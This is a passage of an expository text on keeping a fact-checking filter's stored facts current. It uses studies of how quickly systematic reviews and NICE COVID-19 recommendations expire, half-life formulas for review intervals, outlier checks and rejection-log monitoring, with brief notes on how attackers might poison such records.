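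A dependency record spreads false signals as readily as true ones. A mistaken flag on trial C would switch off the filter rule just as a real retraction would, and an attacker could do the most damage by discrediting a source that supports many conclusions. An attacker could also add a fake justification to keep a false conclusion in. To limit the damage, the owner could require a person to approve any withdrawal that affects more than, say, 20 conclusions. Mistakes are easy to reverse because the program keeps the old justifications. When the owner removes a false "trial C is retracted", the conclusions that went out come back in.

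### How long reviews and guidelines last

Notices and dependency records work only if someone withdraws or replaces a finding. A review date works without that, but the owner has to decide how far ahead to set it.

*How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date?* (Shojania, Sampson and colleagues, 2007) followed 100 systematic reviews of treatments published between 1995 and 2005. A review counted as due for an update when new evidence changed the statistical significance of an important result or changed its size by at least half, or when other important news appeared, such as evidence of a new harm. Reviews were due for an update after a median of 5.5 years, but 23% were due within two years and 7% were already due by the day of publication.

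Advice on a new disease can expire sooner. In *Lifespan of COVID‐19 living guideline recommendations*, McFarlane, Mercer and colleagues (2024) studied 1,182 COVID-19 recommendations from NICE, a British body that issues medical guidelines. NICE searched for new evidence every week and updated individual recommendations as needed. The recommendations had a median lifetime of 739 days. Among those on treatment, the median was 335 days for drugs and 775 days for other measures, such as breathing support. An earlier study had found a median of 60 months for NICE's ordinary guidelines.

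These lifetimes are not strictly comparable, because researchers disagree about when a recommendation expires. McFarlane and colleagues used the date when NICE published a change or withdrew the recommendation, and they counted even an edited link as a change. *Strategies to assess the validity of recommendations*, a plan for another study, uses the date of the first key publication that could alter the advice. That date is closer to what a verifier's owner needs to know, since advice can be out of date for months before anyone changes it. NICE was quick by comparison, publishing updates an average of 29 days after something prompted them.

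### Setting a review date

The half-life $h$ of a set of facts is the time it takes for half of them to expire. If they expire at a constant rate, the share still valid after time $t$ is

$$S(t) = 2^{-t/h}$$

With a half-life of 5.5 years, the formula can be compared with what Shojania and colleagues observed:

| Time since publication | Expired, by the formula | Expired, as observed |
|---|---:|---:|
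| None | 0% | 7% |
| 1 year | 12% | 15% |
| 2 years | 22% | 23% |

To find a review interval $T$, the owner chooses the largest share $p$ of expired facts that is acceptable just before a review, and solves for the time:

$$T = h \log_2\frac{1}{1-p}$$

For $p = 10\%$, the logarithm is 0.152. Multiplying it by 5.5 years gives an interval of 0.84 years, or about ten months. If every entry were valid at the start, about 5% would be out of date on average over the interval, and nine out of ten would need no change when checked. For the COVID-19 drug recommendations, which have a half-life of 335 days, the interval would be 51 days.

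The formula underestimates how many newly published reviews have expired, because some had already expired by publication. An owner can partly correct for this by counting from the reviewers' last search for evidence. Shojania and colleagues found that 4% of reviews had expired within one year of that search and 11% within two. To keep the expired share near 10%, the owner should check a review a little under two years after its search, even if it was published only recently.

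Half of the NICE recommendations had expired by day 739, and three quarters had expired by day 781, six weeks later. At a constant rate, three quarters would not have expired until day 1,478. NICE probably withdrew or merged whole guidelines at about the same time, which the study counted as expiry. If so, the half-life of 739 days partly reflects NICE's administrative decisions.

### Why an average says little about one fact

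A half-life describes a group of facts, which can expire at very different rates. Suppose a knowledge base has 50 facts with a half-life of one year, such as the names of company executives, and 50 with a half-life of 50 years, such as factory locations. Half of the whole collection expires in a little over four years, which is far too long an estimate for the executives' names and far too short for the factory locations.

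The oldest entries in such a collection are not the most likely to be wrong, either. After five years, about 48 of the 100 facts are still valid, and 47 of those belong to the long-lived group. If the owner has already removed the expired facts, the remaining ones need less frequent checks than a typical new entry.

Setting different recheck dates for different kinds of facts helps. Shojania and colleagues found that reviews on heart disease and related topics became due for an update at 2.7 times the rate of others. Reviews whose original trials had disagreed did so at about twice the rate of the rest. Some facts, such as the validity of a safety certificate, have an end date that the owner can store. Others, such as Marie Curie's birthplace, need no recheck date unless the original entry was doubtful.

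When an entry passes its review date, the system should check it and keep using it in the meantime, unless the fact's end date is known. If a filter deleted its systematic reviews after ten months, about nine in ten deletions would be mistakes. The filter would then block true claims that those reviews supported, under the closed-world rule.

Review dates are hard to exploit because a date that comes too early takes some of a reviewer's time but doesn't change a verdict. An attacker would do better to postpone the review of a false entry, so the owner should log changes to the dates as well as to the facts. The review also has to include a search for new evidence, because a reviewer who only confirms that the entry matches its original source will approve a superseded finding.

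### Looking for entries that are probably outdated

Software can help decide which entries to check first. Some facts usually change together, so if a database lists a country's new president but the same cabinet as before, the cabinet is probably out of date. Goudey and colleagues suggest looking for entries that differ from closely related ones. If 40 nearly identical proteins share a label and a 41st has a different one, a curator should check the 41st.

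This method fails when most entries share the same error. In the enzyme class EC 1.1.3.15, where most labels were wrong, a correctly labelled protein could look like the odd one. Software that automatically changed its label to match its neighbours would replace one of the few correct labels. These predictions should therefore only determine the order in which people check entries.

### Using rejected claims as a warning

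A filter's log of blocked claims can also show which of its facts are out of date. Hospitals find faulty rules by counting how often each one fires, and a filter's owner can likewise count how often each stored fact leads to a rejection. Suppose a fact-checker stores the name of a country's president and usually blocks about two claims a week that give another name. After an election, it blocks 60 claims in a week from 45 publications, and nearly all the claims give the same new name. The stored name has most likely expired.

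The owner can group by subject the claims that the snapshot neither supports nor contradicts. This lets the owner notice entirely new facts, which retraction lists and dependency records cannot do. In 1911, a filter with the 1905 snapshot would have blocked a sudden run of claims about Marie Curie and a chemistry prize. An open-world filter would also have to log the undecided claims it lets through.

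A popular hoax produces the same pattern. Early in the pandemic, a filter would have received a cluster of claims that bleach cures COVID-19. If the filter updated itself whenever a cluster was large enough, an attacker could change a stored fact by having hundreds of accounts repeat a false claim. A person should look for evidence when a cluster appears, but should not count its size as evidence.

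Copies of one article should count as one report, and so should answers from one language model, which might repeat an invented fact in thousands of conversations. But a model with an old knowledge cutoff will keep giving the former president's name, which the filter accepts, so there will be no rejections to count.

Many new findings never form a cluster because only a few specialists write about them. The owner can look for these by having a reviewer check a random sample of blocked claims against current sources. This can show that the filter is blocking true claims, but it will seldom catch a particular one. If the filter blocks 10,000 claims a month and the reviewer reads 200, a new result that appears only once has a 2% chance of being read.
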